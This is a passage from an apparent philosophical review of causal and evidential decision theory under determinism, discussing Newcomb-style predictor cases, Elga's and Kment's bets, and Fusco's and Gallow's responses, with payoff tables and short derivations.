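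Ahmed replies that "I will gamble" can express either a prediction or an intention. The addict's record may be irrelevant to the intention, but it is still evidence for the prediction. Schwarz isn't sure about the two readings, but he thinks the argument fails anyway. When the addict starts deliberating, her beliefs about what she will do reasonably depend on her past. Even afterwards, she may doubt her own rationality and expect to do one thing while thinking she ought to do another.

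Schwarz adds that the addict knows her record, whereas decision theory deals with hypotheses about the past. In Newcomb's problem, the hypothesis that a reliable predictor expected you to one-box makes it likely that you will. But the hypothesis gives you no reason to one-box, and since it is only a hypothesis, it doesn't push you towards doing so. So a past event can be evidence about an act without interfering with the agent's freedom to decide whether to perform it. Schwarz agrees with Ahmed that the independence requirement is "implausible and unmotivated".

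The same chapter contains a pair of choices called Psycho Insurance. First you decide whether to press a button. Pressing costs you $1 if a reliable predictor expected you to press, and wins you $1 if he didn't. You then decide whether to bet that his prediction was correct, which wins $0.50 if it was and loses $1.50 if it wasn't. If you take the bet, as you should if you still trust the predictor, these are the totals:

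| | He predicted that you would press | He predicted that you wouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| You press and bet | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| You don't press, and bet | −$1.50 | +$0.50 |

Ahmed uses the case against CDT, but it is also a problem for the independence view. Suppose you start out 70% confident that the predictor expected you to press, and you hold that probability fixed while you choose. Pressing is worth −$0.50 and not pressing is worth 0.3 × 0.50 − 0.7 × 1.50 = −$0.90, so you press. Once you have pressed, Ramsey lets you treat your act as evidence about the past again. You therefore trust the prediction, take the bet, and lose 50 cents for certain. If you had treated the act as evidence all along, you would not have pressed and would probably have won 50 cents.

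Schwarz defends CDT by denying that your probability should stay at 0.7. As you lean towards not pressing, you should become more confident that the predictor foresaw it. Deliberation seems to have three stable end points: deciding to press (worth −$0.50), deciding not to press (worth $0.50), and remaining evenly undecided (worth nothing). He thinks a sensible CDT recommends the best of these, which is not pressing. Ramsey's followers can't use this defence, because it treats what you are about to do as evidence of an earlier prediction.

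It doesn't help Suzie either, because Bet 1 is better by $9 under CDT however her probability for P changes. A causalist who wants her to take Bet 2 has to change what CDT holds fixed.

### The past, the laws and the choice

The blog post *Decision-making under determinism* explains why determinism is a problem for CDT. An agent has no causal control over the past or the laws of nature, so it seems that CDT should hold both fixed. But if the laws are deterministic, together they entail what she does, so CDT can't hold both fixed and still consider a different act.

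Lewis holds the past fixed and lets the laws differ, which causes problems for bets on the laws. In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Adam Elga considers someone who cares only about speaking the truth and is confident that a deterministic theory is true. If asked whether it is true, she should obviously say "yes". But suppose the theory is true and she says "yes". On Lewis's account, if she had said "no", the past would have been the same and a miracle would have made her say it. The theory would then have been false, so her "no" would also have been true. CDT therefore can't rank "yes" above "no".

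Some philosophers instead hold the laws fixed and let the past vary. They say that if Suzie is going to raise her hand, then had she lowered it, the past would have been slightly different all along. P would then have been true, and CDT recommends Bet 2. But Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, constructs a new bet that defeats this version of CDT. He replaces P with the proposition that yesterday's actual state of the world, combined with whatever the laws are, rules out her raising her hand. If the laws would have been the same whatever she did, this proposition's truth value would have been the same too, and CDT again recommends the bet that is certain to lose.

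Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, proposes an account of conditionals on which it is true both that no law would have been broken had you chosen differently and that the universe would have begun in the same way. This matches how people normally talk about choices. But no complete history includes the same beginning, the same deterministic laws and a different act, so an evidentialist may wonder what such an alternative is like as a whole.

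Elga also argues that the problem isn't specific to Lewis's conditionals. He compares two choices for someone confident in a deterministic theory D. In the first, raising her hand is a bet that D is true, and keeping it down is an equal bet that D is false. In the second, she gets a million if the past was of a kind H, which according to D requires her to raise her hand, and an extra thousand if she keeps it down. A causalist wants to raise her hand in the first case and keep it down in the second.

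Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, reproduces Elga's proof that this is impossible if the agent evaluates each act in the same way in both cases. On the supposition that she raises her hand, let *a* be the probability that D and H are both true and *b* the probability that H is true and D false. On the supposition that she keeps it down, let *d* be the probability that H is true and D false, and *f* the probability that both are false. The proof gives zero probability to her doing something D rules out while D is true. Raising her hand in the first case requires

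$$a > d + f$$

Keeping it down in the second case, however small the thousand is compared with the million, requires

$$d \ge a + b$$

Together these imply that *a* is greater than *a* + *b* + *f*, which is impossible because *b* and *f* are positive.

Fusco's solution treats the laws as a very accurate predictor. The agent doesn't know enough about the distant past to work out what the laws predict, so she learns about the prediction by noticing what she is inclined to do. Fusco then uses Skyrms's model of deliberation to argue that the agent need not evaluate both problems from the same starting probabilities.

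This may rescue causalists from Elga's dilemma, but it assumes that an agent's own act can be evidence about the past, which Ramsey denied. Fusco's agent is nearly certain that the laws predicted whichever act she chooses, so she can infer a great deal about the past from her act. Fusco and the evidentialist agree that this inference is sound but disagree about how she should use it.

### Looking into the boxes

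Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, argues that such inferences create an illusion of control. In his example, two boxes always have the same contents. Both hold $100 if an accurate predictor expected you to take the left one, and $10 if he expected you to take the right one. On EDT, the left box is worth $100 and the right $10, so you should pay up to $90 to take the left rather than the right. On CDT, the two are worth the same. Gallow says that you control what you will believe about the money but not how much there is. If a friend were choosing and you could see $100 in both boxes, you would think it absurd for her to pay $90 to take one rather than the other.

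He says the same about information from the future. Santa has wrapped a toy and a lump of coal, one for you and one for your sister. You have a decorative sticker to put on either gift, and a trustworthy oracle has told you that the gift you will choose contains the toy. EDT recommends putting the sticker on your own gift. Roberts argues in an unpublished paper that this is rational, and infers that the sticker would cause Santa to have given you the toy, a conclusion much like Price's about crystal balls. Gallow rejects the inference because, if your gift contains the toy, it would still contain it if you put the sticker on your sister's.

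Gallow's test is to ask what a better-informed onlooker would want you to do. It is persuasive for the two boxes, because the $100 that the onlooker sees in the right-hand box can be taken even if the predictor is certain that your friend will leave it. The test works less well for Suzie. An onlooker who knew that P was true would see that she would win $10 if she raised her hand. But if he also knew the laws, he would know that the laws and the past rule out her raising it, so he could want her to take Bet 1 only by ignoring part of what he knew.

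### When it matters whether the act is predetermined

Kment builds this difference into his theory. He holds that an act's value depends on how likely a good outcome is in possible worlds where the agent does it and all the facts her decision can't affect are as they actually are. She should also assume that the act is compatible with those facts. If they determine what she does, the act she is considering must be the one they determine, so she should use EDT. If they leave her act open, she should use CDT. If she isn't sure whether they determine her act, she should average the two evaluations, with weights that reflect her beliefs about this.

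Suzie is certain that they do, so she should take Bet 2. Kment accepts that he sometimes disagrees with CDT about Newcomb's problem too, and that he must reject the principle that an agent should always take the option that pays more in every state she can't affect. The disagreement is probably wider than it sounds. With a 99% reliable predictor, one-boxing is better by $979,000 under EDT and worse by $1,000 under CDT. If the weights are her credences, and the 99% figure applies whether or not her act is predetermined, she should take one box if she gives predetermination a probability above 1 in 980, and few people can rule it out firmly enough to go lower.

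His theory also draws a sharp line between cases that seem to differ little. Suppose Suzie is certain that the past never fully determines what she does, but always makes one act overwhelmingly likely and leaves a one-in-a-billion chance of the other. Billy changes P to the proposition that the past made Bet 2 the likely act. The unaffected facts now leave her act open, so under the theory as Kment summarises it, she should follow CDT and take Bet 1, which will almost certainly lose her a dollar. If the chance of the unlikely act were zero, then under the same theory she should take Bet 2.

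We can reduce the accuracy further by having P say that an ordinary predictor expected her to take Bet 2. If the predictor is right with probability R whichever bet she takes, EDT values Bet 1 at 10 − 11R and Bet 2 at 11R − 10:

| Accuracy of the prediction | EDT's value for Bet 1 | EDT's value for Bet 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −$1.00 | $1.00 |
| 99% | −$0.89 | $0.89 |
| 91% | −$0.01 | $0.01 |
| 80% | $1.20 | −$1.20 |
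| 50% | $4.50 | −$4.50 |

CDT recommends Bet 1 in every row, while EDT recommends it only when the accuracy is below 10/11, or about 91%. A causalist who thinks Suzie should take Bet 2 when the laws are the predictor therefore has to say how far the accuracy must fall before Bet 1 becomes the better choice, and why. If she says Bet 1 is better as soon as the prediction can fail, then a one-in-a-billion chance of error is enough to change her recommendation. She can avoid this by recommending Bet 1 throughout, but then she must defend a bet that nobody can win when the laws are the predictor. The evidentialist has no sudden change at 100% to explain, but below 100% she again needs a reason to think that the predictor's accuracy with other people applies to Suzie.
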